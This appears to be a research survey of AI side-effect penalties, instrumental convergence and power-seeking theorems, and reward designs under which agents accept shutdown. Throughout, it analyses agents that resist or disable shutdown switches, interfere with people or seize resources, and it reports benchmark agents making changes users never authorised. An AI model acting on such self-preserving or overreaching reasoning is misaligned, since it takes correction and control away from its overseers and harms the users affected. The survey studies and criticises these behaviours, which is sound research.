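$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^{*}(s),\qquad V_i^{*}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

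Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, which is to reach a particular goal state. N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that state from s by the best route, and V_i* is 0 if the agent cannot reach it. D(s) is 1 when the present task has ended and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much later tasks matter relative to the present one.

In the vase example, with β at 1, the extra reward at the end of the task is lower by 0.2γᴺ if the vase is broken. If the later task takes ten steps, the difference is about 0.18, still well above 0.05. The robot takes the shortcut if β is below about 0.28, or if the later task is at least 138 steps away. (Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they can while the agent still completes its present task.)

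If there is a spare vase in the cupboard, either vase will do, and the spare is just as easy to reach, the robot loses nothing by breaking the first one. It therefore drives through the first vase to gain 0.05, even if that vase has sentimental value to its owner.

In Krakovna and colleagues' own version the spare would not have this effect, because each future task is to reach one complete state of the environment, and all states are equally likely. A state in which the first vase is whole remains out of reach however many spares there are. This protects much more, but the protection weakens as more things are broken. A room with 20 fragile objects that nobody can mend has about a million possible states, if we ignore everything else about it. Breaking one object puts half of them out of reach, which lowers the expected reward from future tasks by β/2 if we also ignore the discount. Breaking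 a second lowers it by another β/4. With β at 1, breaking the fifth lowers it by only about 0.03, which is less than the shortcut saves, so a robot in a room where four things are already broken would break a fifth.

An earlier approach rewarded the agent only for remaining able to return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues show that this is the special case in which returning to that state is the only future task. The approach fails when the agent's job requires an irreversible action. For example, an agent making an omelette loses the whole reward when it breaks the first egg, so the reward gives it no reason to avoid further irreversible harm, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

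The extra reward also gives the robot a reason to protect itself. If it breaks by falling down the stairs, or somebody switches it off for good, it can't reach any goal and loses everything in the sum at once. A designer who adds this reward to protect vases may therefore also give the robot a new reason to resist shutdown.

### Blocking what other people do

An agent rewarded for keeping options open has reason to interfere with anything that would remove them. Resisting shutdown is one instance of this fault, and stopping people or other processes from using things up is another. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where the agent takes the sushi off the belt because it could no longer do tasks involving the sushi if a person ate it.

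They define an agent as having an interference incentive if, with the reward for the present task removed, it could collect more of the extra reward than it would by following a default course of action, such as doing nothing. In their smallest example, the world moves irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. The agent gains by preventing the change whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ at 0.99, the agent lets the change happen only if a future task in state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as one in state 0.

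To remedy this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary twin that has followed the default course from the beginning. For each future task, the agent gets credit only when both have reached the goal, so the slower of the two determines the reward. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the twin can't do the sushi task either, and the agent gains nothing by saving the dish. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in environments without randomness, and they tested it in small grid worlds by counting the bad events per episode.

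| Extra reward | Taking the sushi | Breaking the vase | Pushing a box into a corner | Trapping boxes (two-box puzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, compared with the twin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are exact calculations, and even a puzzle with three boxes needed more memory than the computer had. For that puzzle, Krakovna and colleagues used a small neural network to estimate the extra reward instead. The agent with the twin still trapped about one box per episode, compared with three without any extra reward.

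The twin has to follow some default, and it isn't always clear what doing nothing means for a machine that is already running. The comparison also gives the robot no reason to prevent damage it didn't cause, for example by catching a vase that a cat knocks over.

### Penalising changes in ability

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had already proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation. It does use a penalty, but the designer doesn't have to list any harms. The penalty applies to any change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, which they call auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ. Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest expected discounted total of R_i that the agent can get after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

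$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random numbers assigned to states. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals were enough. They took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to reach different goals tend to rise and fall together, so that protecting some arbitrary goals also protects the one the designer should have specified.

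Because of the absolute value bars, the formula penalises the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. The penalty on gains matters when a robot is about to be shut down. A robot that has been shut down can pursue no goals, so disabling the off switch sharply raises its ability to pursue nearly all of them. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain. Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage robots from disabling the switch, so that people could still correct a robot with the wrong reward function.

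A comparison one step ahead does not penalise the robot enough for disabling its off switch. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, and γ is 0.99, disabling the switch now is worth 100. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 99, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. The full method simulates the robot doing nothing for several steps after each choice. By then, the robot that disabled the switch is still running and the one that did not has been off for a while, so the penalty is large.

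Turner and colleagues tried the method in five grid worlds. The full version, which had a perfect model of each world, got the best outcome in all of them. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The reward function didn't mention people, but the method kept the agent away from the person for the same reason that it kept the agent from pushing the crate into the corner.

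Small changes to the formula produced new faults. When the penalty covered only losses, the agent disabled the switch. When the penalty compared the present with the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to somebody. When the penalty compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, earned its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

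To avoid that last fault, Turner and colleagues make a new comparison between acting and not acting at every step. Krakovna and colleagues objected with a case in which an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so a new comparison gives the agent no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues' own baseline, in which the agent never opened the door, does give it a reason. Each baseline fixes the other's problem, but neither group had one that handled both.

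Turner later gave a more formal account of the idea these methods share in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The thesis treats avoiding side effects as a two-player game in which a human tells the agent the true objective only after it has started work. Until then, the agent does best to stay ready for a range of plausible objectives. Turner did not claim to have a method that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power.

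### Tests in larger environments

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley described side effects as a "large and unsolved problem" and introduced a much harder test than grid worlds, which have a few dozen states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns. It gets no reward for leaving the green patterns alone, but the benchmark measures how much it disturbs them by comparing the board with one on which the agent never acted.

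*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. It compares this method with PPO, a standard training algorithm, run without a penalty.

| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
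| Creating patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Creating patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Creating patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | Similar |

These are good results for a method that had no information about green cells. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the boards they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase as training covered more boards. Agents trained with a cruder penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks, but they earned less reward, and usually none where cells appeared at random. As λ, the strength of the method's penalty, rose, the agent became more cautious and finally stopped moving.

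Agents don't reliably do less harm as they become more competent. Burden and colleagues trained agents in SafeLife without a side-effect penalty and scored the damage from 0 (none) to 1 (every green cell destroyed). One type of agent passed 4% of its tasks after 5 million training steps and 30% after 30 million, while its damage score went from 0.23 to 0.25. A better type's damage score fell from 0.32 to 0.24, but most of that drop came before its pass rate had changed much. Agents did the most damage in episodes where they earned middling rewards, and Burden and colleagues suspect that they only partly knew what to do in those episodes.

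*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation for language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers. The method strengthens the penalty after a mistake and weakens it after a safe action.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that act on a computer in response to written requests. In one example, a user asks for a script that appends one file to another and can safely run twice. The agent prevents duplicates by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to touch. On 150 such tasks, recent models did what the user asked 95% of the time, but did so without causing the harm in question only 37% of the time. These figures don't show how often such harm happens in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks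 on which earlier models had caused harm.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower rate on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included a change or message the user had not authorised, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the models guessed instead of asking. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change or message.

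An agent rewarded for keeping later tasks possible would have a reason not to empty the file, since a later task might need it. It would have much less reason to avoid a mistake in one of the office tasks, where a user asks it to forward Alice's email and two emails have the same subject. If it sends the wrong one to somebody outside the company, both emails are still in the mailbox, and the agent can do almost everything it could do before.

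## What the instrumental convergence theorems prove and what critics deny

An agent that benefits from keeping later tasks possible also benefits from staying in working order, because it can't do those tasks if it is broken. Later researchers tried to prove that most goals give an agent this kind of reason to survive. Their critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how far it can be used to predict what an agent will do.

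### Cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent assigns its resources to regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has put there. Actions can use up resources or produce more. Energy and matter count as resources, and so does technology, since some actions become available only to an agent that holds it. The agent picks the plan with the best final state, and it scores a state by adding up a separate utility for each region:

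$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to region i if U_i is the same whatever state the region is in. Suppose a robot runs a factory and is indifferent to the meadow next door, where people live. It has 10 units of energy, and its plan for the factory needs 6. It can use the other 4 to cover the meadow with solar panels, which later return those 4 units and 3 more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch", because it needs some resources but doesn't permanently use them up. They prove that an agent never does worse by adding a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to, as long as the added plan uses only resources that the rest of the agent's plan doesn't need at the time.

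If the 3 extra units would improve the factory, the robot does strictly better by covering the meadow. Otherwise the two plans tie, and it may leave the meadow alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that powerful agents will have reason to reshape the space humans occupy unless their utility function gives weight to the state of that space, and that even giving it weight may not protect it. Say the extra energy raises the factory's utility from 100 to 130. A robot that assigns 20 to an untouched meadow still covers it, while one that assigns 40 does not.

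The model assumes that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so it can't represent a robot that values its factory only while people nearby buy what it makes. The result also depends on the robot not losing resources overall by taking the meadow. If the people in the meadow tear down the panels and the robot spends 8 units defending them, it has lost resources and the proof no longer applies. Zador's argument about retaliation therefore holds only while people can make the robot spend more resources taking the meadow than it gains.

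### Power as access to many outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues asked in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021) which positions allow an agent to do well under many different reward functions. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) simplifies their model so that each action has one certain result and the reward R(s) depends only on the current state s.

Let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest discounted total the agent can get from s. Since we don't know the reward function, we spread our probabilities over the possible ones and call this distribution c. The power of state s is then

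$$\text{Power}_c(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim c}\left[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is the discount-weighted average reward per step that an agent can expect if it acts optimally from the next step onwards.

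Suppose a household robot can accept permanent shutdown or refuse it. If it refuses, it is in the kitchen, where it can stay for good or move permanently to the laundry or the garage. We draw the rewards of the four states independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that shuts down gets one draw, which averages 0.5, so shutdown has a power of 0.5. From the kitchen, the robot can settle in whichever of three states has the highest reward. The highest of three draws averages 0.75, so the kitchen has a power of 0.75.

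The general theorems don't need uniformly distributed rewards, because they rest on a symmetry. Each policy can be described by a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. With γ at 0.9, a robot that shuts down makes 10 discounted visits to "off". One that refuses and stays in the kitchen makes 10 visits to the kitchen, and one that refuses and leaves for the laundry makes 1 visit to the kitchen and 9 to the laundry. Swapping the labels "off" and "kitchen" turns the only list available after shutdown into one of the three available after refusing, so the options after refusing contain a copy of the options after shutdown.

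Turner, Smith and colleagues prove that when one state's options contain a copy of another's in this way, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most ways of assigning rewards. They also prove that, for most assignments, moving to the first state is at least as likely to be optimal as moving to the second, provided the agent can't use some third action to reach the states that follow either move.

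"Most" here refers to a count over every possible way of shuffling the rewards among the states. For any distribution over reward functions, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. For example, if a reward function makes shutdown the robot's best choice, swapping the rewards of "off" and "kitchen" makes refusing the best choice. Each reward function that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with a different one that favours refusing, and some that favour refusing are left over.

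If the four rewards are 9, 5, 2 and 1, for example, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. A far-sighted robot accepts shutdown in the 6 cases where "off" gets the 9, and refuses it in the other 18.

### From 75% to 14%

The proportion in those 18 cases out of 24 holds more generally. Consider a robot so far-sighted that only the state it settles in matters, with the long-run rewards of all four states drawn independently from one continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in 75% of cases, whatever the shape of the distribution.

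Now keep the same rooms and the same choices, draw the rewards of the three rooms uniformly between 0 and 1, and fix the reward for shutdown at 0.95. The robot refuses only if at least one room beats 0.95, and the probability of that is

$$1-0.95^3\approx 0.14$$

So the figure falls from 75% to about 14%, though the robot has exactly as many options as before.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Shuffling the rewards can move the fixed 0.95 from shutdown to any of the three rooms, and in each of those arrangements the robot avoids shutdown about 95% of the time. Three of the four arrangements therefore favour avoiding shutdown, as the theorem requires, and the average over all four is 75% again. But a designer who has built a robot with a high reward for being off is in the fourth arrangement, and the theorem doesn't show how hard it is to build one.

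Turner, Smith and colleagues still concluded that agents maximising their average reward per step, without discounting, tend to avoid shutdown under most reward functions, because designers often represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. They also conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They offered little argument for this, and their environments contain no other agents to harm.

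### Useful things that an agent leaves alone

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue them. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

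He argues that the shutdown theorem doesn't support that stronger claim. At most, it helps to show that an agent already determined to disempower people would resist being turned off. The fact that agents seek power in the theorem's sense doesn't support the claim either, because that only means they put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, as an agent trying to save the whales would also do.

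The best reply is that a reward maximiser tries only to increase its total reward. It takes anything useful whenever the gain exceeds the cost, and a moral objection to robbing banks affects it only if the reward function includes one. So only costs and other terms in the reward can stop such an agent from pursuing what would help it. Thorstad is right, though, that someone then has to show that those other terms will be missing or too small. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this a separate premise in his argument for AI risk, claiming that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Thorstad points out that people often defend this premise by appealing to instrumental convergence, so using it to defend convergence against his objection would be circular.

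He also challenges the counting itself by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent there can move about freely but never leave, and it does only harmless internal work such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem that favoured refusing shutdown now favours going to sleep. For example, if our robot has 97 ways of sleeping, each with its own independent reward, it chooses sleep in 97% of cases.

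A defender could answer that any sensible robot would regard 97 kinds of sheep as much the same. If they all share one reward, the robot stays awake in 75% of cases, as before. But the kitchen, the laundry and the garage might also share one reward, and then the figure drops to 50%. The percentage depends on which outcomes the agent regards as different, so it already assumes something about the agent's goals.

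A better answer is that a robot that stays awake can usually go to sleep later, whereas Thorstad's agent has to choose once and for all. If the robot can still enter Dreamland later, refusing now keeps both the sheep and the rooms available, so it has a reason to enter now only if it would lose something by waiting.

### Even odds and Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes much to Bostrom for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks whether we could predict its choices better than by tossing a coin.

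For a one-off choice between two acts, we could not. Gallow assumes that no outcome has a higher expected value to the agent than any other, and that the agent is as likely to value an outcome a given amount above the average as the same amount below it. Every set of desires then has a mirror image that is equally likely, in which each outcome that was better than average is worse by the same amount. If the original desires favour act A over act B, the mirror image favours B over A. The odds are even whatever the acts are, including when A keeps the agent alive and B destroys it. (An agent can want to die, and this way of sampling makes that as likely as wanting to live.)

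With more than two acts, or several choices in a row, Gallow does find some biases, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result, another is a coin toss between two outcomes, and a third is a lottery among four equally likely ones. If the agent's desires for all these outcomes come independently from the same normal distribution, it chooses the certain result about 38% of the time, the coin toss 33% and the lottery 29%. The agent values an uncertain act by averaging its desires for the possible outcomes. An average is less likely than a single desire to be very high or very low, and the best of three acts tends to be one with a high value.

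The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose that changing them would make it choose a, while keeping them would let it choose between a and b. Even if it cares about the change itself, so that a has a different value with and without the change, it is comparing one outcome with the better of two. When the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

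The last bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. In Gallow's example, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes, the first is the best a quarter of the time, so the agent waits three quarters of the time. Our household robot faces the same choice, with shutdown as the first day's prize. Gallow and Turner's group therefore agree on the arithmetic.

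Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette as a counterexample to the claim that a bias towards having more choices later favours survival. The agent can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, which kills it one time in six. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to pull the trigger than to play safe, because only one plan starts with the safe option and many start with the trigger.

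This odd result requires an agent that may value being alive after two rounds differently from being alive after none. An agent that simply wants to live takes the safe option at once. The game also gives later choices only to an agent that risks the revolver, whereas outside such games an agent that plays safe normally still has choices to make. Gallow's case shows that keeping options open can conflict with staying alive, but it gives little reason to think that it usually does.

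He is equally doubtful about the step from here to human extinction. Other people tend to force decisions on an agent, so a world without them might offer it fewer choices. A plan to get rid of them would also leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how they responded. And an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another without being at all likely to do it. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, though hardly anyone says either.

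### Extreme resources rather than what?

Even if random desires don't settle the matter, instrumental convergence might still follow from the fact that more resources are useful for nearly any goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that whether it does depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal.

Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we have to specify what the action is being compared with. In Sharadin's example, an academic has a 95% chance of tenure if they publish regularly, 75% if they publish now and then, and 0.1% if they never publish. Because they will probably publish regularly, their overall chance is about 91%. Measured against that 91%, publishing now and then works against getting tenure, although it is far better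 than never publishing.

The claim that almost any agent has reason to seek extreme resources is incomplete without a stated alternative. If the alternative is seeking no resources, the claim is plausible but not very alarming, since agents will seldom face only those two options. Sharadin suggests that we could guarantee machines a basic income. If the alternative is seeking moderate resources, the claim would be alarming, but Sharadin thinks it is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with a dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse with the million.

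Sharadin also considers the account that an action promotes a goal by making the world match the goal's content more closely. A world in which I have an extra million dollars doesn't match "I buy gum" any better. But this account also seems to imply that a penniless person has no reason to earn the first dollar, so it proves too much. Sharadin notes that its supporters usually combine it with the account based on probability.

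A reward maximiser already compares each action with the available alternatives, as the critic asks. The reply to him is that success is rarely certain, so extra resources can still help. An agent collecting 32 paperclips, in Bostrom's example, could keep acquiring resources to check its count, and a very cautious gum-buyer could hire a guard for the walk to the shop. Many goals that look easy can benefit from a little more effort, and some, such as computing digits of pi, can use any amount.

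Sharadin answers this in two ways. First, nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended like the one about pi. Second, having extreme resources is different from trying to get them, because the attempt is harder and can fail badly. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of success with moderate resources and a 99.99% chance with extreme resources. If trying to get extreme resources carries a 1% risk of ruin, the agent's chance falls to about 99%, so it should not try. If the risk is one in ten thousand, its chance rises to about 99.98%, so the attempt is worth making.

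That supports Sharadin for agents of ordinary ability but is less reassuring about very capable ones. Gallow warns against assuming that a plan's drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises, because what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants, and we are supposed to know nothing about that. This is fair for effort or lost time, but the probability that a plan fails depends on the agent's ability and circumstances, not on what it wants.

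### When power can be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis in a more general setting. Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume rewards that add up over time, or a universe divided into separate regions. In his model, agents face a finite tree of choices and chance events, and they maximise the expected utility of the final outcome. He defines power as the range of lotteries (assignments of a probability to each outcome) that an agent can bring about from its position.

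Tarsney represents ignorance about goals with a "random agent". We assume this agent isn't indifferent to everything, but otherwise we can't rule out any pattern of utilities and have no reason to think it values one outcome more than another. He then proves how often such an agent chooses the more powerful of two positions, under four definitions of power.

| One position gives more power than another if | A random agent chooses it |
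|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
| It lets the agent shift each of the other's lotteries a little in any direction | With probability 1 |
| It offers every lottery the other offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
| It lets the agent shift each of the other's lotteries a little in any direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

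Survival fits the first definition fairly well. A living agent can sit still and let happen whatever would have happened if it had died, so it gives up nothing by living. This seems to contradict Gallow because the two count outcomes differently. Tarsney's agents care only about the end state, while Gallow's may also care about how they reach it. For Gallow's agents, sitting still and being dead are therefore different outcomes, and either could be better.

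If the household robot can still shut down tomorrow, and the delay doesn't lower the value of doing so, refusing to shut down today is strictly better in 75% of cases and makes no difference in the other 25%. A robot that breaks ties with a coin flip therefore refuses 87.5% of the time.

Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers the first position, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives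 it 1/2 rather than 1/3. We can't tell which position an agent will prefer without knowing how easy it is to please.

Since most real choices open some possibilities and close others, Tarsney expects many to resemble this one. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any expected-utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Whether an agent should try for it depends, as in Shulman's analysis, on its chance of success and on what it can expect if it doesn't try. If failure would leave it with nothing, an agent that already expects 95% of the utility of its favourite outcome should try only if its chance of success is better than 95%.

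The dispute is therefore partly about what the world will be like. Tarsney thinks we may learn little about even the strongest agents from instrumental convergence if they have rivals and risk a lot by grabbing power. We learn more if one agent could plausibly overpower everybody. Even then, conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way, and power over outcomes need not come at other people's expense. For example, if each friend in a group would accept anyone's choice of pizza, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings.

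Tarsney also answers the complaint that better than even odds aren't very much. He writes that a fifty-fifty chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about". That is a good reply to anyone who demands near-certainty, but it works only if actual agents' goals are anything like random, and he says he has given no argument that they are.

### Goals that training has shaped

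Thorstad's last objection to the shutdown theorem is that an agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would lead it to act otherwise. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we added blackmailing and murdering her to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he doesn't think this makes him any more likely to have turned out a criminal.

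He is right about people like himself, because his attitudes to robbery, blackmail and murder have a common source. Whoever taught him that robbing old ladies is wrong did not have to teach him separately about blackmail. The counting argument assumes that attitudes to different outcomes are closer to independent, so that each new outcome is another chance for something to go wrong.

Suppose training has reliably given a robot a value of 0.95 for shutdown and lower values for every other outcome it encountered. After training, it discovers k new lasting outcomes. If its values for these are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it refuses shutdown with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

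| New outcomes | Chance that the robot refuses shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 100 | 99% |

If training has instead taught the robot a general rule, so that it never values a new harmful outcome above 0.9, it accepts shutdown however many such outcomes it discovers. The two robots behave identically in training, so a theorem about trained agents needs an assumption about how values extend to new situations.

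Krakovna and Kramar extended this line of work in a 2023 paper whose title states their conclusion, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Thorstad counts it among the results that build on the 2021 model. Tarsney's complaint that such theorems assume an agent that maximises, or has learned to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards also applies to this paper.

Thorstad expects training to teach something general, at least in systems that learn from huge amounts of text. He accepts that Langosco and colleagues' agents came to collect keys for their own sake, but thinks a language model is much less likely to make that sort of mistake. As evidence, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused,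 explaining that this would cause needless harm.

The answer shows that the model could recognise an outrageous plan when someone described it. It is much weaker evidence about what a model does when it has to find the plan itself and nobody has pointed out the harm. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested often caused damage while doing what users asked, even though a user's file is much easier to understand than the interests of humanity.

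## Rewards, horizons and preferences under which self-preservation disappears

The symmetry theorem shows that only a minority of reward functions favour shutdown, but a designer can choose one of them. Several researchers have worked out how agents designed to accept shutdown would behave. Some designs change the rewards or shorten the period over which the agent counts them, while others give the agent a different kind of preference. An agent that doesn't mind being switched off has one less reason to hurt the person who can do it. It may still have other reasons to do harm, and some of these designs add new ones.

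### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defined death for a broad class of reward maximisers. Their main example is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer could run. It weighs every computable environment it could be in and maximises expected reward. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its policy chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues call this death.

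AIXI's model of the world can represent death because the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. This shortfall was already part of AIXI's mathematics for technical reasons, and Martin and colleagues interpreted it as the probability that the agent dies. For example, if an agent expects one percept with probability 0.7 and the only other possible percept with probability 0.2, the missing 0.1 is its probability of death.

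It has been proved that a reward maximiser treats death exactly like a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards in all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Time spent dead is missing from that sum, and time spent earning 0 adds nothing to it, so the totals are equal. Death is therefore worth 0 to the agent even if the agent has no concept of death and no designer considered the matter.

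Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment and for which death is worth 0. If rewards are never negative and some action has an expected value above 0, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying alive is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the agent lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, and the agent prefers to die.

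| Rewards | Value of living | Value of death | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per step | 5 | 0 | Live |
| 1 subtracted while the agent is alive | −5 | 0 | Die |
| 1 subtracted in death as well | −5 | −10 | Live |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers every policy's total equally. Here it lowers only the totals of policies that keep the agent alive. If the designer models death as an explicit state and subtracts 1 there too, death is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the agent again prefers life by 5.

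A designer could cause this by accident. Suppose a coffee robot loses 1 per step until it delivers the coffee, to make it hurry, and gains 10 on delivery. After that, it has nothing more to gain or lose. With a discount factor of 0.9, it delivers the coffee if the trip takes six steps or fewer. If the trip takes seven or more, the expected total is negative, so a robot at the top of the stairs does better to destroy itself by falling down them.

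Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. Designers would not have to specify a forbidden action and then stop the agent from getting round the rule. Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

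The shift in rewards gives the agent no reason to treat other people better. If living is worth −5 and somebody is standing in front of the stairs, the agent will push them aside even if it is penalised for doing so, as long as the penalty is below 4.5, because it can then jump at the next step. An act that kills the agent and other people at the same moment, such as an explosion, is even harder to deter, because the penalty would have to arrive in a percept and the agent never receives another one. An agent with positive rewards would at least lose its future rewards by causing the explosion.

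### Confidence that comes from surviving

An agent that does value its life may still stop protecting it, because it takes its own survival as evidence that the world is safe. Suppose a robot starts out believing there is a 50% chance that a corridor is safe and a 50% chance that each trip along it has a 10% risk of being fatal. If the robot survives 20 trips, which would happen only 12% of the time in the dangerous corridor, its estimate of the chance that the corridor is dangerous falls from 50% to about 11%. After 50 trips, the estimate is about 0.5%.

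Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's belief moves this way whatever the true risk is. Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from that. If AIXI survives long enough, its estimate of the chance that its next action will kill it approaches zero. An owner who had sent 100 robots down the dangerous corridor would see the risk, since only about 12 would be left after 20 trips each.

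The result covers only actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump off a cliff but never does. It gets no evidence about jumping, so it may keep believing that a jump would kill it. The agent therefore stays wary of dangers it has always avoided and becomes careless about those it has repeatedly survived. The bias also applies only to the agent's own death. An agent survives accidents that kill someone else, so it can learn from them if they affect its observations or rewards.

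### A horizon that ends at the door

An agent that counts only the next few rewards gains little from a long life. A commenter in *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven agents*, an online discussion, imagines a superintelligent child who wants as many sweets as possible in the next ten minutes and cares about nothing after that. The child won't conquer the world to increase sweet production, because there isn't time, but it would have a reason to stop anyone who tried to take the sweets away during those ten minutes. Similarly, the coffee robot gained 0.1 by disabling the human even when it had only one coffee to deliver.

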